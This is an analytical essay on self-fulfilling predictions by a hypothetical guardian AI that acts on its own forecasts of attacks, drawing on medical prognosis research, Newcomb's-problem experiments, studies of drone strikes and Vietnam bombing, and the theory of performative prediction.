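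The third element covers two mechanisms. A prediction may change the thing it is about, as when a child learns more because a teacher expects it, or it may change only how people measure that thing, as when the teacher marks generously. King and Mertens use this distinction to explain how extra patrols can seem to raise crime. People in the area may behave as before, but more officers record more of what they do. A guardian could confirm its own forecasts in the same way if it raided a house and its analysts, expecting a plot, read ambiguous notes as plans for one. A forecast that a bomb will explode in a named city leaves less room for interpretation.

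King and Mertens also separate cases by what would have happened without the prediction. They call a prophecy *transformative* if the outcome would not have occurred otherwise, and *operative* if the prediction brought about an outcome that would have occurred anyway by another route. A *self-securing* prediction would have ensured the outcome, but something else produced it first. The prophecy was transformative in at least 85 of the 95 attacks by a hundred raided groups like B. The rest, which the record also lists simply as attacks, may include some that the raid provoked from groups that would otherwise have attacked later, and some that went ahead as planned, unaffected by the raid.

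### Whether a true prediction can be at fault

The obvious defence of the guardian is that it correctly predicted the groups would attack. King and Mertens answer this argument with a story about police captains who receive daily predictions of where crime will be high. Nobody knows that a software bug has made the predictions random.

Three police captains receive the same worthless predictions of where crime will occur. Captain Deployment sends more officers to the predicted places, where they record more crime, and after a month she is pleased with the predictions. Captain Rotation uses them to share out the hard patrols fairly, without changing the number of officers anywhere. She finds no more crime in the predicted places than elsewhere and starts looking for the fault. Captain Avoidance sends her officers away from the predicted places to spare them stress, so they record little crime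 there, and she also learns that something is wrong. Captain Deployment has the least reason to doubt the predictions, because her own orders made them come true. King and Mertens call such mistakes "errors without error signals".

When the response to a prediction can make it true, as in the story, its truth is weak evidence for the method behind it. The forecast of 0.95 was the correct probability of an attack after a raid, but it was a bad reason to raid. The guardian's mistake began before the raid, when it took 0.95 to be the probability that the group would attack anyway, which was 0.10. King and Mertens call this a "process mistake", which means treating something as independent of one's own activity when it isn't.

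Process mistakes also make it hard to hold anybody responsible. The forecaster can say she only made a prediction, and the officer can say he only relied on it. A guardian AI would both forecast and act, which removes this excuse, but its builders could restore the excuse by buying the forecasts from one company and the raids from another. King and Mertens observe that businesses already get advice to separate their data scientists from the managers who use the predictions.

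King and Mertens are less convincing when they argue that self-fulfilling predictions are exceptional because other predictions that affect their outcomes usually reveal their errors. An error signal can also mislead. An inspector who stopped raiding groups like A because they made few attacks would bring back 35 attacks per hundred groups. For groups like B, no error signal appears when the inspector needs one.

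### Models that rank patients well while more of them die

Medicine provides a close parallel, because doctors often use a predicted outcome to decide who gets treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that has given radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. Its researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the new policy denies them radiotherapy. But their tumours respond better to it, so the policy withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit.

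Suppose the hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones (the numbers here are invented), and it treats anyone whose predicted chance of survival is above 50 percent. The model correctly estimates from the old records that 60 percent of patients with slow-growing tumours survive, compared with 40 percent of those with fast-growing ones.

| | Everyone treated | Model decides who is treated |
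|---|---|---|
| Survivors among 100 patients with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| Survivors among 100 patients with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The AUC, or area under the curve, measures *discrimination*, a model's ability to rank cases. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. It rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because 20 more people have died, which widens the gap in survival between the two kinds of patient. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

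A calibration check does reveal the change, because the model still predicts 40 percent survival for fast-growing tumours when only 20 percent of those patients survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on the old records stays calibrated in use only if, for each kind of patient, the treatment is the same as before or makes no difference to the outcome. A model that changes outcomes must therefore lose its calibration, whether it helps patients or harms them. If the researchers then refit the model to the new records, it will predict 20 percent for fast-growing tumours. That forecast leads the hospital to withhold radiotherapy, and without radiotherapy 20 percent survive, so the calibration check will pass again and the deaths will look like the natural course of the disease.

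One of their results applies directly to a guardian. Suppose nobody acted on a danger before, and a model now triggers action in the cases it rates most dangerous. If the model's AUC rises, the action is doing harm, because provoked groups are easier to tell apart from harmless ones. If it falls, the action is helping, because pacified groups are harder to tell apart. The result assumes that there are only two kinds of case, that their proportions stay the same, and that the earlier policy treated both alike. It also requires a record of what happened before anyone intervened, which a guardian against unprecedented catastrophes would not have.

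The paper's evidence comes from proofs and simulations, with no patient data. In the simulations, using a harmful model sometimes raised its AUC by more than 0.1, even when the treatment helped on average and its effects were not extreme. The example does reflect real practice, since doctors use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor predicted outcome.

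### Withdrawing life support

When doctors withdraw life support because they expect a poor recovery, the patient's death can hide a mistaken forecast. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes Hans, a 62-year-old in a coma after a cardiac arrest. Tests suggest severe brain damage, and his doctors expect that he will never recover a tolerable quality of life. They agree with his family to withdraw life support, and he dies, so nobody will ever find out whether the prognosis was wrong.

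Suppose a test gives a hundred such patients a poor prognosis, and 20 of them would have recovered with continued treatment. If doctors withdraw life support from all hundred, all the patients die, and the test has the same perfect record as one that was right about every patient. In terms of the reaction function, a forecast of certain death is consistent here whatever the baseline risk, because withdrawing life support is fatal.

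Biggs required that somebody misread the causation in a self-fulfilling prophecy, but Hans's case doesn't depend on anyone doing so. His doctors and family know that withdrawing life support will cause his death, and King and Mertens, who discuss a similar patient, accept that such a decision can be made without a process mistake. The doctors make a mistake later if they grow more confident in the test because it has never been wrong. A guardian could make the same mistake about its forecasts even if it understood perfectly what its raids did.

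Evidence suggests that some of these prognoses are too pessimistic. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* reports on 2,391 people who survived a cardiac arrest but were comatose, of whom 1,431 died after doctors limited or withdrew life support. In a review of those deaths, 38 experts judged that 913 of the patients, or 63.8 percent, had had a chance of recovery. The experts could not observe what would have happened with continued life support, and "a chance" may be a small one. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* found that, at one hospital, almost all patients who died of their brain injuries did so after doctors withdrew care. Doctors there also limited treatment early for about a third of patients with an indeterminate prognosis.

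The best counter-evidence comes from patients whom doctors kept alive. *Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* describes a hospital where doctors combined several kinds of test and usually waited at least seven days before deciding whether to continue life support. They sometimes continued it despite poor findings, and none of these patients made an unexpected late recovery during long-term follow-up. If families and doctors tended to continue treatment in the more hopeful cases, the lack of late recoveries is even stronger evidence. It supports careful prognosis at that hospital, and doctors could observe it only because they did not act on every poor forecast.

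### When people know that an AI has predicted their choice

Unlike comatose patients, the people a guardian watches can react to a forecast about them. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, ran four preregistered online experiments with 1,305 people, based on a puzzle from decision theory called Newcomb's problem. In the basic version, participants could take both Box A and Box B, or only Box B. Box A contained $1. The researchers told them that an AI had already predicted their choice. Box B contained $3 if the AI had predicted that they would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both.

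The contents were fixed before the choice, so taking both boxes always paid a dollar more. Giving up that dollar makes sense only to people who see their own choice as a sign of what the AI predicted. In the first study, of 200 people, 41 percent took only Box B when they believed an AI had predicted their choice, and 26 percent did so when a random wheel decided the contents. In the second, of 601 people, 42 percent took only Box B after a chat with the AI, 45 percent did so without a chat, and 15.3 percent did so with a random device. Across both studies, the AI's supposed prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.45 to 4.70.

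A third study, of 303 people, replaced the boxes with everyday situations, such as deciding whether to attend a second job interview after the first employer has predicted whether you will. People made the choice equivalent to taking only Box B in 26.7 percent of cases when an AI had made the prediction, 36.6 percent when a human expert had, and 10.6 percent when there was no prediction. People therefore defer to predictions by human experts as well as by AI.

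The software in these experiments made no real predictions. Participants had no information about its accuracy, but in the second study they guessed on average that it would be right about 62 percent of the time. Taking only Box B pays more only if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time, even for someone who treats their choice as evidence of the prediction, so the average guess does not justify giving up the other box. People who took one box and people who took both gave similar guesses. Naito and Shirado think the two groups differed in how closely they tied their actual choice to the one they expected to make, but they inferred this from a model of the choices and didn't measure it in each person.

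Participants never saw the prediction before choosing, but knowing that it existed changed what some of them did. Keeping forecasts secret would therefore not remove every disclosure effect if people knew that the guardian was forecasting their behaviour.

The fourth study tested whether such predictions become more accurate over time. Its 201 participants played five rounds and learned the prediction and the result after each. The AI always predicted that 100 of them would take only Box B and that the other 101 would take both boxes. The share of correct predictions rose from 50.7 percent at the start to 59.2 percent at the end, although the AI never changed its prediction for anyone. Nearly all of the gain came from the people predicted to take both boxes. By the last round, about 69 percent of them were taking both, compared with about half of the other participants. An observer who saw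 only the rising accuracy might think that the AI was learning.

Naito and Shirado say the pattern is consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy, but it doesn't require faith in the AI. A prediction of both boxes left Box B empty every time, so anyone who took only Box B earned nothing in that round and had a good reason to switch. Participants' average estimate of the AI's accuracy stayed at about 58 percent throughout. The study had no comparison group whose Box B was empty for some reason other than a prediction, so it can't separate the prediction's influence from that of the payoffs. If the payoffs explain the change, it is an intervention effect, and it resembles the raids on Group B more closely than a change caused by belief would.

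### From boxes and hospitals to violence

None of these studies measured how people respond to a forecast that they will be violent. Naito and Shirado's participants made their choices alone, for a bonus of at most $4, and nobody accused them of anything or used force against them. In the hospitals, doctors caused the predicted deaths by withdrawing care, and their patients could not retaliate. An armed group has members who may disagree, leaders who may want revenge, and reasons to hide its plans. A raid may anger, frighten or disable it.

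The size of the reaction matters as much as its direction. With a baseline risk of 0.10 and a threshold of 0.30, a second consistent forecast exists only if a raid adds at least 20 percentage points to the risk of attack. The experiments with boxes and the studies of comatose patients don't measure that increase. Any estimate has to come from places where police or soldiers used force against people they considered dangerous, and some of those people, or their relatives and neighbours, took up arms afterwards.

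## Counterterrorism that creates new adversaries

Intelligence officers use the word *blowback* for the reaction that makes groups like B dangerous, which is new hostility, or new adversaries, created by an action meant to reduce a threat. The word appears in the CIA's secret history of the 1953 coup in Iran, in which the agency and British intelligence overthrew the prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh. Donald Wilber, who helped plan the coup, wrote the history in 1954 and warned officers to keep in mind the possibility of blowback against the United States. The scholar Chalmers Johnson popularised the term with his book *Blowback* in 2000. Secrecy was essential to his idea, because people who don't know what their government has done abroad mistake retaliation for an unprovoked attack. Writers on counterterrorism now use the word for the results of open operations too.

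### How force can raise a threat

The most familiar form of blowback is recruitment. A strike kills or injures bystanders, and some of their relatives and neighbours join the group it was aimed at. In 2009 the counterinsurgency specialists David Kilcullen and Andrew Exum argued against US drone strikes in Pakistan on these grounds, writing that every dead noncombatant left behind an alienated family with a desire for revenge. In *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, a study of American bombing in Vietnam, Dell and Querubin (2017) point out that people whose livelihoods a war has destroyed also have less to lose by joining an insurgency, and that angry civilians may stop telling the government what they know.

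Killing a group's leader can increase its violence even if the group gains no members. The new leader may lack the authority to restrain followers who want to attack, or rivals may fight over the succession, as two commanders of the Pakistani Taliban did after a drone killed their leader, Baitullah Mehsud, in 2009. In a 2021 article, the political scientist Anouk Rigterink compared drone strikes that killed the militant leaders they targeted with strikes that missed. Luck plays a large part in whether a missile hits, so the groups whose leaders survived are a fair guide to what the other groups would have done if their leaders had survived. Groups carried out more attacks after a hit than after a miss. In three of the six months after a strike, the difference was statistically significant, ranging from about 48 to 70 percent.

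Some groups attack to provoke the government into overreacting. *The Propaganda of the Deed* (Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Eric Dickson, 2007) models this strategy with an extremist faction, a more moderate one, and a population that chooses between them without knowing how much the government cares about its welfare. An indiscriminate response to an attack can damage the economy, and it is also evidence that the government doesn't care whom it hurts. Either effect can move support from the moderates to the extremists. The strategy can also fail, since a careful response gives people a reason to think better of the government.

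A guardian with a known threshold would be easy to provoke, because extremists could work out how alarming they need to look. In Vietnam, as Dell and Querubin describe, American rules of engagement let forces attack a village without warning if any fire came from nearby, so anyone with a rifle could bring an air strike down on other people's homes.

Violence can also begin before the guardian acts, if people expect it to. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

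Suppose the leaders of an armed group would rather not fight. They think the group would lose 10 units of whatever they value if it were raided by surprise, and 2 if it struck first and then faced retaliation. If they put the chance of a raid at q, their expected loss from waiting is 10q, so striking first looks better whenever q is above 0.2. A leaked forecast above the guardian's threshold would easily convince them, and a rumour might. The attack then fulfils the forecast through a disclosure effect alone, since no raid has taken place. Making raids gentler could remove the danger even though better forecasting would not. If the leaders expected to lose less than 2 in a raid, striking first would never be worth it, however strongly they suspected one was coming.

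### A group's membership as a stock

Whether recruitment outweighs what the raids achieve is a matter of counting members in and out. If a group has N members at the start of a month, at the end it has

N + a − e − K + mH.

Here *a* people join and *e* people leave for ordinary reasons. The raids remove *K* members and harm *H* bystanders, and each harmed bystander leads to *m* recruits on average, so the raids change the membership by *mH* − *K*.

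Suppose a group has 50 members, and ordinary joining and leaving balance. A raid removes 10 members but harms 4 bystanders, each of whom brings in 3 recruits. The group gains 12 members and grows to 52. The break-even point, K/H, is 2.5 recruits per harmed bystander. If the guardian carries out the same raid every month for a year, it will remove 120 members, but the group will have grown to 74. A report that listed only the 120 removals would make the raids look successful. American commanders in Vietnam understood this arithmetic and aimed for what they called the crossover point, at which the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the south, lost more people to death and defection than they recruited. The commanders had unreliable body counts and no comparable count of recruits.

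In a 2005 article, Edward Kaplan and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to suicide bombings in Israel. They couldn't observe the number of potential attackers, which they called the "terror stock", so they inferred changes in it from the pattern of bombings. Their estimates implied that Israel's targeted killings brought in enough recruits to raise the rate of bombing. The researchers attributed the later decline in bombings more to preventive arrests than to the killings. Recruitment seemed to rise with the deaths of suspected militants but not with those of Palestinian civilians. If that holds elsewhere, the formula above leaves out an important term, because a raid that harms no bystanders could still enlarge the group.

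In January 2025 US Secretary of State Antony Blinken estimated that Hamas had recruited almost as many new militants as it had lost in the war with Israel in Gaza. Reuters reported that month, citing congressional sources familiar with US intelligence, that the group had taken in 10,000 to 15,000 people since the war began and that many were young and untrained. These figures are for total recruitment, a + mH. We can't tell from them how many recruits the war itself produced, since Hamas was already recruiting before it.

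The same arithmetic can be applied to the American drone campaign in Pakistan. *The Impact of Drone Warfare on Suicide Bombings in Pakistan*, by Saeed and Spagat, tabulates the New America Foundation's counts for 414 strikes, which killed between 1,910 and 3,071 militants, between 245 and 303 civilians, and between 211 and 328 people whom the foundation could not classify. On those counts, the strikes would have enlarged the militant groups only if each civilian death brought in at least 6 to 13 recruits. If all the unclassified dead were civilians, as few as 3 might have been enough. Wounded survivors and strangers angered by the news could also have joined, so the number needed per civilian death may be lower.

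Removal and recruitment also happen at different speeds. In the example, the group falls from 50 to 40 members on the day of the raid. If the 12 recruits arrive at 3 a month, it has 43 members after one month and 52 after four. Somebody who counted attacks for only a few weeks after the raid could find a real decline and miss the growth that followed. The new members would also be less skilled than the ones they replaced, which would delay the growth in attacks further.

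### Drone strikes in Pakistan

The CIA carried out its first drone strike in Pakistan in 2004. Nearly all of the campaign's strikes hit the Federally Administered Tribal Areas, a region on the Afghan border. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about the campaign's effect on terrorism.

In *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan*, Johnston and Sarbahi compared the seven agencies of Pakistan's tribal areas week by week from January 2007 to September 2011. They controlled for lasting differences between agencies and for anything that affected all seven in the same week, such as a religious festival. They also argued that the exact week of a strike was close to random, because it depended on cloud cover, the availability of armed drones and the approving officials' work schedules. Agencies suffered 0.88 militant attacks a week on average, but 0.68 in weeks with a strike.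 Deaths and injuries from attacks also fell, and attacks did not appear to shift into neighbouring areas. They caution that their results do not support claims of an effect beyond the week of the strike, and that they had no data on recruitment.

The assumption about timing is open to doubt. Saeed and Spagat argue that Pakistani intelligence passed the CIA the locations of militants it knew had carried out attacks, so violence may have led to strikes as well as the reverse. Mahmood and Jetter (2019), in *Military Intervention via Drone Strikes*, explain that the resulting error could go in either direction. Strikes will seem to cause attacks if the United States strikes because it expects an attack, and will seem to prevent them if militants who are moving between hideouts are easier to hit but too busy to attack.

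To get round this, Mahmood and Jetter used wind as an *instrumental variable*. Drones fly badly in strong gusts, so wind cancels some strikes more or less at random, and Mahmood and Jetter assumed that gusts in the tribal areas don't affect terrorism in any other way. If more attacks follow calm days than windy ones, the extra strikes are probably the cause. The final version of the work, *Gone with the wind* (Mahmood and Jetter, 2023), covers 420 strikes from 2006 to 2016 and concludes that they increased terrorism over the following days and weeks. It attributes to the strikes up to 19 percent of all terrorist attacks in Pakistan in that period, with more than 3,000 deaths. Anti-American protests also increased. In the 2019 version, an ordinary regression that ignored the wind found no relationship between strikes and later attacks.

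Haddad, Hennicke and colleagues (2023), in *Comment on “Gone with the Wind”*, reproduced every result. They then compared windy days only with calm days in the same year, and the link between wind and strikes disappeared. The F-statistic, which here measures how strongly wind predicts strikes and which economists like to see above 10, fell from 19.4 to 1.1. In 2013 and 2014 there were, if anything, more strikes on windy days. The original result therefore comes largely from less windy years having more strikes. Those years may have differed in other ways that affected terrorism, so the 19 percent estimate is much less secure than the ingenuity of the method suggests.

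Saeed and Spagat used cloud cover, rain and the closure of a drone base instead of wind. They counted only suicide bombings, from July 2008 to the end of 2016. They estimated that each strike caused at least one suicide bombing somewhere in Pakistan within a month, usually within 400 kilometres, and that 27 to 33 percent of all suicide bombings in the period were reactions to strikes. Strikes that killed leaders provoked the largest reactions. The weather is a more convincing source of random variation than the base closure, which came during a diplomatic crisis that may itself have affected militants.

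Shah (2018), in *Drone Blowback*, took the more direct approach of asking people why militants had joined. He interviewed 167 well-informed adults from North Waziristan, the most heavily targeted agency. Most knew of somebody in their clan or village with links to militants, but none thought losing a relative in a drone strike was the reason. He also used a 2017 police survey of 500 detained terrorists in Sindh, a province far from the strikes. Asked what finally drew them into a terrorist group, 41 percent gave unemployment or money, 40 percent religion and 16 percent psychological problems. Shah concluded that there was no evidence of a direct link between strikes and recruitment.

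His evidence would reveal a common motive but could easily miss a rare one. Saeed and Spagat object that many of the interviewees were elders, officials and lawyers, whom the Taliban often attacked and who may have viewed the strikes more favorably than other people did. They add that most Pakistanis could support strikes while a small minority hated them enough to take up arms. The 12 recruits in the stock model would be about one in 30,000 of the 361,000 people counted in North Waziristan in the 1998 census. In the police survey, 41.4 percent of the detainees said they had come to see violence as justified because they thought the West opposed Islam, and anger about drones could have contributed to that answer.

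| Researchers | What they compared | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnston and Sarbahi | Agencies in weeks with more or fewer strikes | Militant attacks in or near the struck agency in the same week | Fewer attacks |
| Mahmood and Jetter | Windy and calm days | Attacks anywhere in Pakistan over the next days and weeks | More attacks |
| Saeed and Spagat | Cloudy or wet periods and clear ones, and the periods before and after a base closed | Suicide bombings anywhere in Pakistan over the next month | At least one more per strike |
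| Shah | Nothing (interviews and a police survey) | Reasons for joining a militant group | No link to strikes |

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different places, periods and outcomes. The number of attacks depends on how many members a group has and how often each member attacks. Militants may hide for a week after a strike on their agency, which would explain the decline that Johnston and Sarbahi found. Their allies in distant cities may retaliate in the same month, which would explain the increases in attacks across the country. Neither effect requires new recruits, so Shah could be right too. Retaliation within days almost certainly comes from existing members, since a grieving relative would rarely join a group, train and carry out an attack so quickly.

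Comparisons between individual strikes could miss the effect of militants expecting strikes. Asfandyar Mir and Dylan Moore, whose 2018 work Saeed and Spagat summarise, concluded that the drone programme as a whole reduced violence in the tribal areas, and that 75 percent of the reduction came from this expectation, which restricted militants' movements and undermined trust within groups. In Schelling's example, expecting force causes violence instead. Whether the expectation reduces or causes violence depends partly on whether the people who fear a strike can hide from it.

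Some of the disagreement remains. Johnston and Sarbahi found fewer attacks when strikes killed leaders, while Rigterink, and separately Saeed and Spagat, found more. The difference in time frame, one week versus several months, might explain this, but nobody has tested it. If Haddad and colleagues are right about the wind, Mahmood and Jetter's estimate may not need to be reconciled with the other findings.

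### Bombing by computed score in Vietnam

The closest historical case to a guardian AI acting on computed risk comes from the Vietnam War. From 1969, the United States used a computer to rate the security of hamlets in South Vietnam, based on American advisers' answers to 169 questions about local security, politics and economic life.

1. For each of 19 groups of related questions, the computer began by treating five classes as equally likely, from A (very secure) to E (very insecure).
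2. It updated those probabilities with each answer, using a table of how likely a hamlet of each class was to give that answer.
3. It awarded 5 points for A, 4 for B and so on down to 1 for E, and averaged the points using the updated probabilities.
4. It rounded the average to a whole grade, so that 4.4999 became a B and 4.5001 became an A.
5. It combined the 19 rounded grades, two or three at a time, into one overall grade.

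The officials who allocated air strikes saw only the overall grade, which they considered along with troop positions and enemy movements. The exact cutoff between two grades was arbitrary. For one group of questions, the designers took the probabilities from a survey of field officers. The answers varied so widely that the designers discarded the most extreme and averaged the rest.

This arbitrariness let Dell and Querubin measure what the bombing did. They recovered the original answers and probability tables, recalculated the unrounded scores, and compared hamlets just below a line with hamlets just above it. The two groups had been similar in the years before. In the next quarter, the share of months with air or artillery fire nearby was 5.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below a line, compared with an average share of 28 percent. Over the rest of the American war, the gap averaged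 4.4 points. Ground troops and development teams did not respond to the score as air and artillery fire did.

In a 1969 trial, the computer calculated the scores but nobody sent them to the planners. Hamlets just below a scoring cutoff received no more bombing afterwards than hamlets just above it, so the score changed what happened to a hamlet only when somebody could act on it.

Dell and Querubin divided the differences in the hamlets' later outcomes by the differences in bombing. The table gives the estimated effect of going from no bombing to the average amount, in a sample of about 12,000 hamlets.

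| Outcome | Average | Effect of average bombing, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Village has a local Viet Cong guerrilla squad | 38% | +27 |
| Viet Cong political organisation is active | 25% | +25 |
| Armed Viet Cong are present in the hamlet | 19% | +15 |
| Viet Cong attack local forces, officials or civilians | 16% | +9 |
| Local government collects taxes systematically | 70% | −25 |
| Children have access to primary school | 88% | −16 |

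The guerrilla squad matters most for recruitment because its members were part-time fighters from the village. An increase therefore suggests that local people joined, and units arriving from elsewhere cannot explain it. Dell and Querubin also found little evidence that bombing one village made its neighbours safer. They think grievances probably contributed more to the increase than economic damage did, because the economic effects were weaker and came later.

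The worse security then lowered the next quarter's score, which made further bombing more likely. A hamlet could get a lower grade because of an arbitrary cutoff, receive more bombs, and become as insecure as its grade implied. In terms of the reaction function, the response to the score moved actual security towards the level the score indicated.

The standard error of the guerrilla squad estimate allows an effect anywhere from about 5 to 49 points, and the estimate for attacks is weaker still, significant only at the 10 percent level. The table also extrapolates from a gap in bombing of about 4 points to a change of 26, assuming that each further month of bombing has the same effect. The method measures only the effect of bombing on borderline hamlets. Planners with detailed intelligence about an important target would have bombed it whatever the hamlet's grade, and those strikes may have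 worked better.

Two checks make the main finding more credible. Hamlets on either side of the line between C and D were bombed about equally often, in roughly half of all months, and their later security did not differ. The effects also looked much the same in the data that South Vietnamese officials kept collecting for a year after the Americans left, which makes it less likely that the finding arose because American advisers exaggerated the enemy's activity to justify bombing. Opinion surveys by South Vietnamese interviewers were also consistent with the finding.

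Dell and Querubin also compared neighbouring hamlets on either side of a boundary between two military regions. The US Army relied on firepower on one side, while the Marines on the other lived among the villagers and built schools and clinics. Hamlets on the Marines' side suffered fewer Viet Cong attacks, and their residents thought better of the Americans and of their own government. Other differences between the two services may have contributed, and we cannot tell from the comparison whether either approach was better than leaving the hamlets alone.

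Unlike a guardian's forecast, the Vietnamese score described a hamlet's present condition instead of predicting an attack, and people made the final decisions. The estimated 9-point rise in attacks would also fall well short of the 20 points that Group B needs for a second consistent forecast. But the hamlet system had four lines between its five grades, so a decline too small to cross a single large threshold could still take a hamlet over the next line, and several such declines could add up. Planners bombed near a hamlet in 5 to 10 percent of months around the line between A and B, and in 55 to 75 percent around the line between D and E.

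Results from other wars vary. Jason Lyall found in 2009 that after Russian artillery shelled Chechen villages, often roughly at random, substantially fewer insurgent attacks came from them than from similar villages that were not shelled. Luke Condra and colleagues found in 2010 that insurgent violence in Afghanistan rose over the six weeks to six months after counterinsurgents killed civilians, but they found no such pattern in Iraq. A guardian could not use the size of the reaction in one war to predict its size in the next.

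### When an attack looks like proof

Soldiers and officials have to interpret a violent response without a natural experiment to show whether they caused it. When heavy firepower did not end the war in Vietnam as quickly as American commanders expected, they concluded that they had not used enough. The same evidence also fitted the view that the firepower was creating enemies.

Suppose a guardian raids a group, the group then attacks, and an official wants to know what kind of group it was. Whether or not it is raided, a harmless group attacks with probability 0.1 and a dangerous one with probability 0.6. If the official thinks these are the only two kinds and that they are equally common, the attack seems to be strong evidence that the group was dangerous, raising the probability from 50 to 86 percent.

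Now suppose the official allows for a third kind, a provocable group, which attacks with probability 0.1 if left alone and 0.6 after a raid. If all three kinds are equally common, the attack leaves a 46 percent chance that the group was dangerous, a 46 percent chance that it was provocable and an 8 percent chance that it was harmless. The attack makes it unlikely that the group was harmless, but it can't show whether the group was dangerous or provocable. As with the ninety-five attacks by groups like B, more data from raided groups would not help distinguish the two.

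Ten similar groups that nobody raided would be far more useful evidence. About six would attack if they were dangerous, and about one if they were provocable. Exactly one attack would be nearly 250 times as likely if the groups were provocable. In Vietnam, the rounding produced such a comparison by accident, though the hamlets above the line received fewer bombs rather than none. A guardian that raids every group above its threshold has no such comparison, and would sometimes have to leave a group alone to get one.

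The groups left alone must also believe that the guardian will leave them alone. If Schelling's reciprocal fear is at work, a group that expects a raid may strike first even though no raid is coming. Its attack would be recorded as unprovoked, and fear of the guardian would be counted in the comparison as evidence of danger.

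## Learning from a record the guardian has altered

Engineers who maintain predictive models rarely leave some cases without intervention for comparison. When a model's forecasts become less accurate, they usually retrain it on the latest data. This works well if the world has changed for other reasons, but if the guardian's raids changed it, the new model learns from outcomes that the old model helped to produce.

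Suppose the guardian retrains once a year, and its forecast for groups like A is the share of them that attacked the year before. Its first data come from a year without raids, so it forecasts 0.40. This is above the threshold of 0.30, so it raids all the groups, and 5% of them attack. The retrained model forecasts 0.05, the guardian does not raid, and 40% attack. The next model forecasts 0.40 again, and the forecasts continue to alternate between 0.40 and 0.05 indefinitely.

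On average, 22.5% of groups attack each year, compared with 5% if the guardian raided every year. Every forecast is wrong by 35 percentage points, but over any even number of years the average forecast and the average attack rate are both 22.5%, so an inspector who compared only the averages would miss the errors.

### When retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out the general theory of retraining in the paper that founded the study of performative prediction. They describe a model by its parameters θ, the numbers that determine what it forecasts for each case, and the distribution map D turns θ into D(θ), the population of cases that results from using the model. A loss function ℓ(Z; θ), such as squared error, measures how badly the model does on a single case Z. The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the population it brings about:

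PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z drawn from D(θ).

Here θ is both the model being tested and a cause of the test data. Ordinary retraining does not account for the second role. Engineers collect data from D(θₜ), the population that the current model produced, and choose the parameters with the lowest average loss on those data as θₜ₊₁. A model is *performatively stable* if this procedure returns it unchanged, and a *performative optimum* if no other model has a lower performative risk.

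For groups like A, the model is a single number, p. The value of p that minimizes squared error on a fixed population is the share of groups that attack, so retraining replaces p with g(p). The model is stable when p = g(p), which means the forecast is consistent.

Whether repeated retraining reaches a stable model depends on three quantities.

- The sensitivity ε limits how strongly the population responds. If the parameters of two models are a distance d apart, the populations they produce are at most εd apart. The distance between populations is the "earth mover's distance", the least average distance by which somebody would have to move the cases in one population to turn it into the other.
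- The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss, as θ varies, changes when the case or the parameters change.
- The strong convexity γ is a minimum on how sharply the loss curves upwards as θ moves away from its best value.

If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and each retraining multiplies the distance from it by at most εβ/γ. With squared error and a single forecast, β and γ are both 2, so ε must be below 1. This means that a change in the forecast must always cause a smaller change in the true probability.

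The graded raids that gave Group A a consistent forecast of 0.26 meet this condition. Each extra percentage point on the forecast reduced the risk by 0.875 points, so ε is 0.875. Starting from 0.40, retraining gives 0.14, 0.37, 0.17, 0.34 and so on, alternately too low and too high, and the error shrinks by an eighth each time. The forecast comes within one percentage point of 0.26 and stays there after twenty retrainings, or twenty years if the guardian retrains annually.

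If full raids began at a forecast of 0.4 instead of 0.5, a consistent forecast would still exist, at about 0.24, but retraining from 0.40 would never reach it. A forecast of 0.40 would bring full raids and an attack rate of 0.05, and a forecast of 0.05 would bring no raids and an attack rate of 0.40, as with the threshold. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) proved a general version of this for medical risk scores in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. If interventions reduce risk smoothly as the score rises and, near the one consistent value, risk falls by at least a point for each point the score rises, repeated updating ends up alternating between two values unless it starts at the consistent one.

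With a raid threshold, g jumps, so no finite ε bounds the response and the theorem does not apply. Perdomo and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which an event happens only when the forecast is below ½, as with the adversary who wanted to discredit the guardian. Retraining then makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

Keeping the data from earlier years can damp the swings. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) proved in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining on earlier rounds as well as the latest one converges for a broader class of problems, and they observed faster convergence on several benchmarks. With graded raids, the average of the first two attack rates, 0.40 and 0.14, is already 0.27. However, no method can converge on a consistent forecast if none exists. If a guardian with a threshold forecast the average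 of all past years, it would end up hovering around 0.30, much like the guardian that chose its forecasts at random. Its forecasts would be steadier than those of the guardian that swings, but on average 30 groups in every hundred would attack each year, rather than 22.5.

### Why a stable forecast can be a poor one

A stable forecast matches the world it produces, but the guardian may have been able to choose much better worlds. The table compares three forecasts for groups like A under the original graded raids.

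| Forecast | Attacks per 100 groups | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26, the stable forecast | 26 | 0.19 |
| 0.34, the performative optimum | 19 | 0.18 |
| 0.50, which brings full raids | 5 | 0.25 |

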